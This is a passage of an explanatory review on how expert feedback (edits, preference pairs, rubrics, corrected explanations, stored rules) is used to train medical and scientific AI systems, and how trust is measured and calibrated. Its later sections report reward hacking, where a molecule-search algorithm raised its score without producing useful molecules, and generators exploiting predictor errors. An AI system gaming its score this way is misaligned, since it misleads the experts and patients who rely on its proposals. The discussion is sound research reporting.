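# Expert feedback on AI proposals in science and medicine: how it is used in training and what it does for trust

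## What is expert-in-the-loop validation, and what counts as trust?

Expert-in-the-loop validation means that a qualified person judges an AI system's output, called an AI proposal, before anyone acts on it. The person may be a radiologist checking a suspected haemorrhage, a physician reading a draft note, or a chemist deciding which suggested molecules to make. Many developers also record the judgement (a label, correction, ranking or comment) and use it to change the system. A judgement used this way is called expert feedback, and one cycle of proposing, judging, updating and testing the new version is called a feedback round.

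For example, suppose a language model reads the notes from a patient's hospital stay and drafts a discharge summary for the next doctor. In the first round, the draft leaves out that the team stopped a blood thinner on day three, although a progress note records it. The physician adds this, along with a potassium result that the laboratory phoned in an hour ago and that isn't in the notes. She also changes the paragraphs to bullet points because she prefers them, then signs the summary. The developers collect several thousand pairs of drafts and edited summaries like these and train the model to produce the edited versions.

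In the second round, the new model drafts a summary for a different patient. It includes stopped drugs more reliably, but it also includes a potassium value that no laboratory measured, because it was trained on edited texts containing results that have no source in the notes. The physician must now catch an error that the old version did not make. If the developers run both versions on a held-out reference set, meaning expert-judged cases never used for training, they can see both the improvement and the new error. They can then drop the unsupported edits and train again.

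In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 encounters from a commercial product that drafts clinical notes from recorded visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's inputs could not support. They then trained three open models on edited discharge summaries. Training on raw edits brought the drafts closer to what clinicians write but also increased unsupported content. Training on filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided that increase. Another language model simulated these edits from clinician-written summaries, so the size of either effect in a working hospital is still unknown.

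### Three loops under one name

"Human in the loop" covers arrangements that differ in how much of a correction remains in the system once the patient has gone home.

In sign-off, a physician corrects the AI's draft and the corrected text enters the record. This can protect the current patient, but the model and its instructions stay the same, so the corrections don't improve later drafts.

Steering changes what surrounds the model without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. A team might add a rule to the model's instructions ("list every stopped drug"), store past corrections for the model to consult, or move the threshold at which an alert fires. In *Use First, Trust Later?*, a study of how health care staff view AI regulation, providers said their imaging system raised too many alerts, and managers told physicians to set the threshold to suit their own needs. The approval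 processes they worked under required devices to stop retraining after deployment, which frustrated one respondent, who said, "I wish I could teach it."

Retraining changes a model's weights, using one of several training methods. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes how radiologists on the NeoMedSys imaging platform label new scans and refine the model's outlines. These cases are then used to retrain the model, called VIOLA-AI, in near real time.

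The three carry different risks. A careless sign-off affects one patient. A badly chosen threshold affects every patient until someone notices, though resetting it then takes only a minute. A bad batch of training edits can change the model's behaviour on cases very different from the edited ones, and the surest remedy is to restore the previous version.

A one-off validation study is none of these. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) is a typical example. It compared summaries by models and by physicians for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, from 2019 to 2022. The patients had left hospital long before the comparison was made. It could inform a decision to adopt such a tool, but it was not a way to correct a patient's record or update a model.

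Such a study also measures performance at one date, and performance can change afterwards. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation, all with fixed models and thresholds. None consistently maintained the performance it had at validation. The predicted risks diverged from the observed ones, often before the systems became measurably worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The decline was more closely associated with changes in which data arrived, and how late, than with changes in the patients. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that workflow caused the decline, but it is evidence against assuming that a good validation result will last.

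One answer is to check a system's output repeatedly. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation for systems already in use to draft patient summaries. Physicians name three facts that a patient's summary must contain, and a jury of ten language models votes on whether each fact is there. Even repeated checking is only monitoring until someone uses the results to change the system.

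*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a systematic review from Deakin University in Australia, searched two databases for work published from 2020 to mid-2025 on healthcare AI systems that clinicians can correct after deployment. It kept 15 studies from 3,466 records. In ten, clinicians could review or override an output but the model did not change, which is sign-off. In the other five, their feedback went into retraining the model. No study fell into the middle category, which the reviewers call "moderation". They propose their own designs for it, such as letting clinicians adjust decision thresholds within set limits.

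At most three of the five retraining systems could count as retraining after deployment. CLARUS is a prototype that its makers tried on synthetic data and a kidney cancer dataset, and the review describes COVID-Net Biochem as involving clinicians during development. The review would also miss some changes made in practice, because its search required phrases such as "human in the loop" or "explainable AI". It would not find, for example, a radiology department that moves an alert threshold without publicizing it. The review is therefore a fair guide to what researchers had published by mid-2025, but not to what hospitals do. In the published record, a clinician's correction usually affects only the case they are reviewing.

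The idea of a tighter feedback loop is over twenty years old. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes how machine-learning specialists once grouped protein structures for biochemists. The specialists computed a grouping, met with the biochemists to hear which proteins did not belong together, then adjusted the settings and brought a new version to the next meeting. Interactive machine learning, a term that Fails and Olsen introduced to human-computer interaction research in 2003, replaced the meetings with small, targeted updates made immediately. Their Crayons system let people with no training in machine learning teach an image classifier by painting over the pixels it had got wrong. In later experiments, participants taught a robot using active learning, where the algorithm chooses which examples people label. They found the stream of questions annoying,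 and some lost track of what they were teaching. Experiments also showed that people gave more praise than criticism, enough to steer some learning algorithms away from the goal.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Whether any of these loops "builds trust" depends on what trust means. The definition that best suits the question comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with machines. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. The discharging physician is in that position, since she cannot recheck every line against two weeks of notes and her signature is on the document.

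Reliance is behaviour, in this case what she does with the draft. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

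Trustworthiness is how much trust a system merits. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the medical literature for often using "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. Drawing on a workshop of 14 academic experts, the paper argues that trustworthiness arises among the people and institutions around a tool and is not a feature of the tool itself. This view has some merit, since a physician who trusts a drafting tool may really be trusting the colleagues who maintain it. But those colleagues still need to know how often the drafts are wrong, and for that purpose trustworthiness can be defined more narrowly as how reliably the system performs on a given kind of case.

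Calibrated trust is trust that matches this reliability. Lee and See call trust above the system's capability overtrust, and trust below it distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system, which carried them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, while some paper-mill operators distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust also has to match the model's reliability on each kind of output, not just its average. If a model is nearly always right about medications but often wrong about follow-up appointments, a physician who trusts every line moderately will waste effort checking the medications and miss errors in the appointments. Retraining makes calibration harder because each update can change where the model makes errors.

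Studies measure trust in at least three ways, including questionnaires and usage rates, and the results are not interchangeable. Questionnaires record how people say they feel about a system in general. Usage rates measure behaviour, which also depends on factors other than trust. For example, MedAgentBrief, the drafting tool that Grolleau and colleagues built, stayed in routine use at Stanford for six months after its pilot ended in October 2025. In April 2026 the hospital turned it off ahead of a similar tool from its records supplier, according to Stanford University (2026). Usage fell to zero whether or not physicians' trust in the tool had changed.

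The third measure is whether people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, which Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance. It requires ground truth, the best available fact about each case, such as a confirmed diagnosis. Take 100 proposals, of which 80 are correct and 20 wrong, and three invented readers:

| Reader | Proposals accepted | Correct ones rejected (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Right decisions |
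|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80 | 4 | 4 | 92 |
| Indiscriminate | 80 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The selective and indiscriminate readers have the same usage rate, but only the selective reader can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The reader who accepts everything makes more correct decisions than the indiscriminate reader, but only because the system is usually right. That reader would also let every error through. This habit of accepting output without enough checking is called automation bias. All three readers might give the system the same score on a questionnaire.

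Experiments show that people can follow a system regardless of its accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they never saw the answers, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

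Solving puzzles is very different from practicing hospital medicine, and the first experiment used undergraduates. There is little evidence on experts more generally. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices. Still, the result points to a gap in many loops. The developers receive the physician's corrections, but often no one tells her whether the lines she accepted were true.

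### When experts disagree: Cohen's kappa

A loop that learns from experts also inherits their disagreements, so studies usually report how far the experts agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who sort cases at random will still coincide on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

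*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through an example with 20 fetal heart traces. Two obstetricians both call 6 traces abnormal and 11 normal, and disagree on the other 3, so the observed agreement (p_o) is 17/20, or 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. By chance they would both say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of cases and both say "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. With only 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00, which is a good reason to distrust a kappa reported without an interval.

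Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high if one category is rare, as serious errors in drafts may be. For example, two reviewers might each read the same 100 summaries, with one flagging 7 as dangerous, the other flagging 8, and no summary flagged by both. They would have no agreement about which summaries are dangerous, which is the question that matters, but they would still agree on the other 85, the same rate as the two obstetricians. Kappa would be about −0.08.

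Grolleau and colleagues asked seven physicians whether each key fact was present in AI-drafted discharge summaries. When each physician was compared with the majority of the other six, the average kappa was 0.67. A jury of language models reached 0.81 against the full panel on the same summaries, and 0.75 on summaries from a second system. If physicians disagree this often about something as simple as whether a fact is in the text, a system that learns from one physician's corrections will absorb some of that physician's idiosyncrasies. Kappa also measures only agreement, and experts can agree and be wrong, so an assay result or a confirmed diagnosis is a better standard where one exists.

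### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who recommend feedback loops tend to claim both that repeated expert feedback improves the proposals and that it produces trust the system deserves. To test the first claim, developers have to run each new version and its predecessor on the same held-out reference set and score both against ground truth, or against a panel whose agreement they report. Establishing the second requires a record, for each version, of which proposals experts accepted or rejected and whether each was correct. Rising questionnaire scores or usage rates are not enough.

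The first claim can be true even when the second is false. Suppose several rounds of feedback cut the errors in the table's example from 20 per hundred proposals to 5, and the selective reader is so impressed that she starts accepting every proposal. She now lets through 5 errors per hundred proposals, up from 4.

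## How does an expert's judgement change the model?

When a physician finds that a draft discharge summary has again left out a stopped blood thinner, she can record her judgement in several ways. She can rewrite the draft, or compare two drafts and pick the one that mentions the drug. She can write a criterion for scoring later drafts, such as "lists every drug stopped during the stay". If the system shows which parts of the notes influenced its output, she can mark the parts it should have ignored. She can also write an instruction that the model will read before every new draft.

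Developers can retrain the model on an expert's rewrites, choices, criteria and marks, while an instruction only guides its responses. These forms of feedback also differ in how much of the expert's time they take and how many later cases one judgement affects.

### Training on corrected outputs

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce the expert's version. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the corrected text become more probable. For one example, the quantity that training reduces, known as the loss, is:

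loss = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the input, such as the patient's notes, and y_t is token number t of the corrected summary. π is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the notes and the summary so far, and Σ adds up the terms for all tokens. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability close to 1, and a lot if the probability was low.

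A lightly edited summary is mostly the model's own text, to which it already assigns a high probability, so the words the physician added have the strongest effect in training. This helps with the stopped drug, which the notes mention, but does harm with the telephoned potassium result, which the model could not have predicted.

Clinicians who edit drafts as part of their job produce training data with almost no extra work. Writing ideal answers from scratch takes much longer, and training on them may not carry over to new questions. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *ClinAlign*, using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 3,000 of the questions, each with three answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy the criteria. The model's score on those questions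 rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the 2,000 questions kept for testing fluctuated without lasting improvement.

A language model wrote the target answers, so this is weak evidence about physicians' own edits. Jeong and colleagues had more success with simulated edits, but only on discharge summaries, which are probably more alike than open-ended health questions.

### Learning from choices

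Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one. A preference pair records such a comparison. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024) explains that supervised fine-tuning needs a prompt and a good answer, while training on preferences also needs an answer that the expert rejected. When an expert edits a draft, the edited version can serve as the good answer and the original as the rejected one.

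The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an expert preferring answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, this gives 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 69%. Scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would also give 69%, because the result depends only on the gap. A gap of zero gives an even chance, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

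The model therefore allows for disagreement among experts, which is common. Three physicians each compared the answers in Lyu and colleagues' 7,034 pairs, and they were unanimous on only 55.2% of them, with an overall kappa of 0.47. The team kept only the majority's choice, so the data don't distinguish a two-to-one split from a unanimous choice. Keeping the separate votes would have shown which choices were close.

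Developers once needed two steps to train on such data. They first fitted a separate reward model to predict the scores. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which replaces the two steps with one.

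Their derivation starts from a known result. For any reward r, the best possible model under the drift penalty is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π_ref is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so Z(x) cancels. What is left depends only on probabilities that the two language models can supply:

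loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the input, y_w the answer the expert preferred and y_l the one she rejected.
- π_θ is the model in training. π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning.
- Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable training has made that answer. Multiplied by β, it acts as the answer's score.
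- σ converts the gap between the two scores into the Bradley-Terry probability that the expert picks y_w. The −log makes the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability of the expert's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the model's probability of generating the preferred answer and halves its probability of generating the rejected one. With β at 0.5, the gap between the scores is 0.69, the predicted probability rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. With β at 0.1, the same change raises the predicted probability to only 53%, so the model must move further from its starting point to fit the expert's choice equally well.

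Each training step in direct preference optimization makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as the older two-step approach. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

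However, the loss compares whole answers and doesn't identify which words decided the expert's choice. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) argues that this is an advantage because uniform supervision teaches expert-like logic across the entire response. Measurements on radiology reports suggest otherwise. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, found that training put little of the reward on the medical phrases that determine whether a report is correct.

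The study attributes part of the problem to how developers build the pairs. Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers commonly use an existing human-written report as the preferred answer. The model can then learn to recognise the human style, and it gets better at predicting preferences while its clinical accuracy stops improving. Our physician's edits carry the same risk, since a model could fit her preferences largely by using bullet points.

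*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) also warns that irrelevant differences in wording obscure the clinical ones. It lists several earlier attempts to build better pairs, such as weighting them by clinical relevance or ranking a model's outputs with measures designed for medical reports. Where experts have the time, a simpler precaution is to show them two drafts that differ in little more than one clinical fact.

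### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric records the reasons for a judgement. Instead of writing "B is better", the expert writes that a good answer names the warning signs, says when to seek emergency care and does not give a dose without knowing the patient's kidney function. During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a second model, the judge, checks each against these criteria. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of reinforcement learning, then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. For example, if the answers meet six of ten criteria on average, one that meets eight becomes more probable and one that meets four becomes less probable.

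The expert doesn't have to see these answers, so a single rubric can supply thousands of scores. But good rubrics are hard to get in sufficient numbers, and ClinAlign is an attempt to produce them cheaply. Lyu and colleagues, from Ant Group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, started with 103,575 questions that people had asked chatbots and kept the 7,034 that were medical. Each question came with two answers. After physicians voted on which was better, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria that reflected their choice. One physician reviewed the draft and a second audited the changes, and they repeated this until both agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

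The work took 111 physicians a total of 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per question. If those hours include the voting, each reading took roughly a minute, which is quick for checking up to 20 clinical criteria.

To cover more questions, the team sorted the rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. They grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 reusable principles. Under one principle, if a case can't be resolved without an examination or test, the model should say so and avoid a definitive diagnosis. GPT-5.1 then classified 16,872 new questions, looked up the principles that applied to each (22.9 on average) and turned them into rubrics without physicians writing them.

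The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each kind of rubric. The table gives its percentage scores on HealthBench, on the benchmark's hardest questions, and on the safety and ethics part of another test, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, overall | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
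| Revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Made from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Made from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

GPT-5.1's draft rubrics raised the score on hard questions by 16 points, and the physicians' edits raised it by another 1.7. The edits helped more on HealthBench overall, adding 4.1 points, but the safety and ethics score was 3.6 points lower than with the drafts. That drop is hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' argument that the edits made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The drafts already contained some expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 wrote them knowing which answer the physicians preferred. The experiment therefore measures what editing the rubrics adds to choosing a preferred answer, and does not show that physicians were unnecessary.

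The evidence for extending rubrics to more questions is stronger. Rubrics made from principles did about as well as the physicians' own on HealthBench, and adding new questions improved all three scores. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computing, training on more distinct questions worked better than repeating fewer of them. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, trained on the full set scored 33.4% on the hard questions, compared with 31.6% for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and 34.7% for the specialised medical model Baichuan-M2. Gains on multi-step reasoning were smaller and less consistent.

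*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used experts to improve the system that writes its rubrics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the rubrics from a fixed set of expert instructions and a pool of worked examples. In each cycle, medical professionals reviewed a batch of 500 rubrics, corrected invented facts and added missing steps. The corrected rubrics then joined the pool of examples for the next cycle. The pass rate under strict expert review reached 96.4%, and the resulting dataset covers about 50,000 medical questions. The pass rate does not show how much adding corrected rubrics to the pool helped, because the same generator with a fixed set of good examples might have done nearly as well.

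ProMedical also handles safety differently. An ordinary rubric adds up points, so an answer can make up for dangerous advice by being thorough. Geng and colleagues score each answer for essential content (S₁, from 0 to 1), extra qualities such as empathy (S₂) and the number of safety violations (S₃). They then combine the scores:

reward = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + m) − λS₃

The clip function keeps the useful part between 0 and 1 + m, where m leaves room for bonuses and α sets their size. The penalty λ is at least 1 + m. For example, if m is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, a perfect answer with one violation earns 0, the same as a harmless answer that meets none of the criteria.

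The team built a reward model to supply these scores during training, evaluating one criterion at a time. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but a pair of answers with ten criteria becomes ten training examples, each with its own preferred answer. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels and agreed with human experts 93.2% of the time. On 795 test cases that physicians had annotated double-blind, the finished reward model ranked 86.55% of answer pairs correctly overall, compared with 76.42% for GPT-5. It detected 86.8% of safety violations, so about one in eight would escape the penalty.

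According to the paper's abstract, the trained answering model, built on Qwen3-8B, improved by 22.3% in accuracy and 21.7% in safety. These figures almost exactly match the gap between the reward model and untrained Qwen3-8B as judges (86.55% against 64.30% overall, and 87.39% against 65.64% on safety). They are therefore better evidence that the training produced a good judge than that it produced a good medical adviser. Geng and colleagues also report that their answering model outscored versions trained with other reward signals on their own benchmark and on HealthBench.

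Neither project tested its model with patients or in a clinic. A higher HealthBench score means that more of an answer's content matches criteria physicians wrote in advance, but the score doesn't measure whether the person who asked understood the answer, acted on it or got better. The scores also depend on automated judges. The judge that Lyu and colleagues used in training agreed with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's own judge, on 87.6% of criteria, so by that standard roughly one reward signal in eight was wrong.

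### Correcting the explanation

Experts who only compare a model's outputs cannot tell when it gives the right answer for a bad reason. For example, an X-ray classifier might recognise pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on its images. An expert who sees only the correct diagnosis will confirm it, and training on that confirmation will strengthen the model's reliance on the label.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning to deal with this. The system picks a case, as in active learning, but shows the expert its prediction with an explanation, such as the words or image regions that influenced it most. If the prediction is wrong, she corrects it. If both are right, she does nothing. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the features that should not have counted. The system then trains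 on copies of the case in which those features vary at random while the label stays the same, which makes them useless for predicting the label.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, also put the correction directly into the loss, adapting a penalty that Ross and colleagues had devised. For one image, and leaving out the factors that balance common and rare classes, the loss is:

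loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂h_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

A_d is 1 if the expert has marked region d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the predicted class probabilities p_k would shift if the network's internal signal for that region, h_d, changed slightly. Training therefore penalizes the model for being sensitive to any region she has marked, and λ₁ sets the strength of that penalty. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

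Researchers tested the method on images of sugar beet leaves, some of which they had infected with a fungus. A network that used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, told healthy from diseased samples with 99% accuracy. Its explanations showed that it was recognising diseased samples by changes in the gel under the leaf as the disease developed. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, and that single decision provided a mask for every image. After retraining, accuracy on the original images fell to 95%.

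To test whether the network had improved, the team replaced the background in the test images with an average colour. The corrected network was 82% accurate, while the original was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. With a different replacement colour, the figures were 87% and 81%. The method did not fully work on a second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs, which never completely stopped using the background.

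Clinical versions exist, although the evidence for them is thinner. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues applied the approach to pneumonia and the coronavirus. Their team included radiologists and lung specialists from Frankfurt's university hospital. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a system by Yan and colleagues for diagnosing skin cancers. The system translates a model's internal features into scores for concepts people can understand, which helps users find and remove misleading ones.

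In *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025), physicians outlined the relevant regions on 100 chest X-rays, chosen mainly to help with pleural thickening, a rare label that the model often got wrong. The team then retrained the model with and without a penalty for relying on areas outside the outlines. AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose from 0.613 to 0.675 with the penalty and stayed at 0.613 without it, so the improvement came from the outlines. The improved model still found only 37.5% of positive cases, and 84% of its alarms were false.

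In a separate study with ear images, six specialists took about 22 seconds to outline each finding. Each specialist spent 6 to 19 minutes over three to five rounds of correction and retraining. Even so, one said, "I still don't want to spend too much [time]" on the work.

The approach also depends on explanations that reflect what the model is doing. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on detecting shortcuts in chest X-ray models, cites findings that some heatmaps stay nearly identical after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. A physician who corrects such a heatmap may be correcting an outline of the image's edges. The sugar beet test is more convincing than a better-looking heatmap because it changed the suspicious feature and measured the effect on the predictions.

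### Changing the examples and rules

All of these methods need a training run. Developers can avoid one by storing the expert's judgement outside the model, as an instruction, a worked example or a rule that the system looks up when needed. ProMedical's example pool works this way, since Gemini's weights stayed the same between cycles. Lyu and colleagues also gave rubrics based on their principles to models they had not trained, and the models used the rubrics to revise their own answers. Scores on the hard HealthBench questions rose over the first few revisions and then levelled off.

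In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested how widely stored corrections apply. Their system, FD-SCoPE, answers questions about a table of 159 records from cancer immunotherapy trials. Many questions concern facts that the table implies but does not list, such as which platinum drug a treatment includes. When someone corrects an answer, the system writes a short program to derive the right value, checks the program and keeps it for later questions of the same kind.

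The team simulated corrections to 299 questions by supplying the reference answers, and the system turned them into 24 programs and 72 approved database queries. On 1,201 other questions, its F1 score, which penalises both missing and incorrect values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. For questions about dosing schedules, it rose from 21.0% to 93.1%. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had not simply memorised answers. Real experts would make some mistakes that the reference answers don't, so these gains are probably close to a best case.

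In one case, the system had correctly answered all 17 questions about a group of drugs called anti-VEGF agents. After feedback, it applied a rule from a neighbouring category to those questions, and its score on them fell to 5.9%. Roy Choudhury and colleagues concluded that an expert must approve each rule before the system uses it.

### Choosing between the methods

| Form of feedback | What it can fix | How soon it takes effect | How to undo a bad update |
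|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected outputs | Recurring omissions and errors in a narrow task | After developers collect a batch and retrain | Restore the old weights, remove the bad edits and retrain |
| Preference pairs | Qualities that experts recognise more easily than they can write, such as a clear explanation | After developers collect a batch and retrain | Restore the old weights, remove the bad pairs and retrain |
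| Rubrics | Long answers that must meet many requirements at once | Usually slowest, because experts must first agree on the criteria and developers must test the judge | Restore the old weights, correct the rubric or judge and retrain |
| Corrected explanations | Right answers that depend on an irrelevant feature | After retraining, which can follow within one session if the model is small | Restore the old weights, remove the mask and retrain |
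| Instructions, examples and rules | Missing definitions, local conventions and known exceptions | At the next question | Delete or edit the entry |

Instructions and rules have a large advantage in the last column. Each stored rule has an author and a date, and someone can remove it without changing the others. Training blends thousands of judgements into the same weights, so restoring an earlier version removes the good corrections along with the bad. But a rule helps only if the system retrieves it for the right case and the model can follow it, and adding rules won't teach a model to detect a faint fracture.

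Being able to remove a rule easily also doesn't help until someone notices the problem. One update ruined FD-SCoPE's answers on anti-VEGF drugs but still raised its overall score by seven points, because only 17 of the 1,201 test questions were about those drugs. A team that looked only at the overall score would have kept the rule.

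## How does iterative feedback work in scientific research, and what has it achieved?

A physician can check a draft summary against the patient's notes in a few minutes, but to find out whether a proposed molecule works, a research team has to make it and then run an assay, a laboratory test of what it does. This is slow and expensive, so teams usually test molecules in batches, and the AI systems that design them run for long stretches without new measurements. Several teams have tried using chemists' judgement as feedback between batches.

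Such systems usually have two parts, a generator and a predictor. The generator produces candidate molecules. The predictor, trained on past measurements, estimates a property of each candidate, such as the probability that it binds a certain protein. The estimates feed into a score, and training makes the generator produce more molecules that score well.

### Why a generator exploits the predictor's errors

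A predictor trained on a few hundred molecules is reliable mainly for similar molecules, but a generator can produce millions that are nothing like them. For example, if one in a thousand generated molecules binds the protein, and the predictor passes 90% of the binders and 1% of the rest, then out of a million molecules it passes 900 binders and 9,990 non-binders. More than nine in ten of the molecules it passes are therefore wrong. Training the generator on the predictor's score makes this worse, because the score rewards both kinds equally and the generator drifts towards whatever features the false binders share.

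The pressure can be enormous. Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, used a generator called REINVENT, which writes molecules as strings of text. Its training moves the probability of each molecule x towards a target:

log p_target(x) = log p_0(x) + λ s(x)

Here p_0 is the probability before optimisation, s is the score, between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the score counts. (The published equation has a minus sign before λ, evidently by mistake, since that would make high-scoring molecules rarer.) With λ at 128, the value used in the simpler experiments, overrating a molecule by 0.1 multiplies its target probability by e^12.8, or about 360,000. A few hundred training steps move the generator towards that target but not all the way there.

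In *GEMS*, Robinson, Weissbach and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to look for safer antioxidants. The algorithm makes new molecules by recombining and mutating the best of the previous generation. Without human help, it filled its top 100 almost entirely with single-ring molecules crowded with hydroxyl groups. Adding these groups improves the computed estimate of antioxidant activity but can also make a molecule unstable and hard to synthesise. Nearly half of the candidates contained a type of amine that chemists treat as a warning of toxicity. Robinson and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward hacking, in which a search raises the score without producing what the score was meant to measure.

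One remedy is to keep the generator close to the molecules the predictor was trained on. When Nahal and colleagues tried this, it gave the lowest prediction error of any approach in one of their two tasks. But it also strongly limits what chemistry the generator can explore, which defeats much of the purpose of using one. The alternative is to correct the predictor's errors on the new kinds of molecules the generator is starting to propose.

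### Asking a chemist before running an assay

Nahal and colleagues do this with two alternating loops. In the generation loop, a generator called REINVENT runs for 250 steps and produces 128 molecules at each, or 32,000 in all. It stores the high-scoring molecules but limits how many can share a core structure. In the feedback loop, an algorithm picks a small batch of the stored molecules, a chemist judges whether each one has the predicted property, and the predictor is retrained on the chemist's answers. After five batches, the generator runs again, using the retrained predictor to score molecules.

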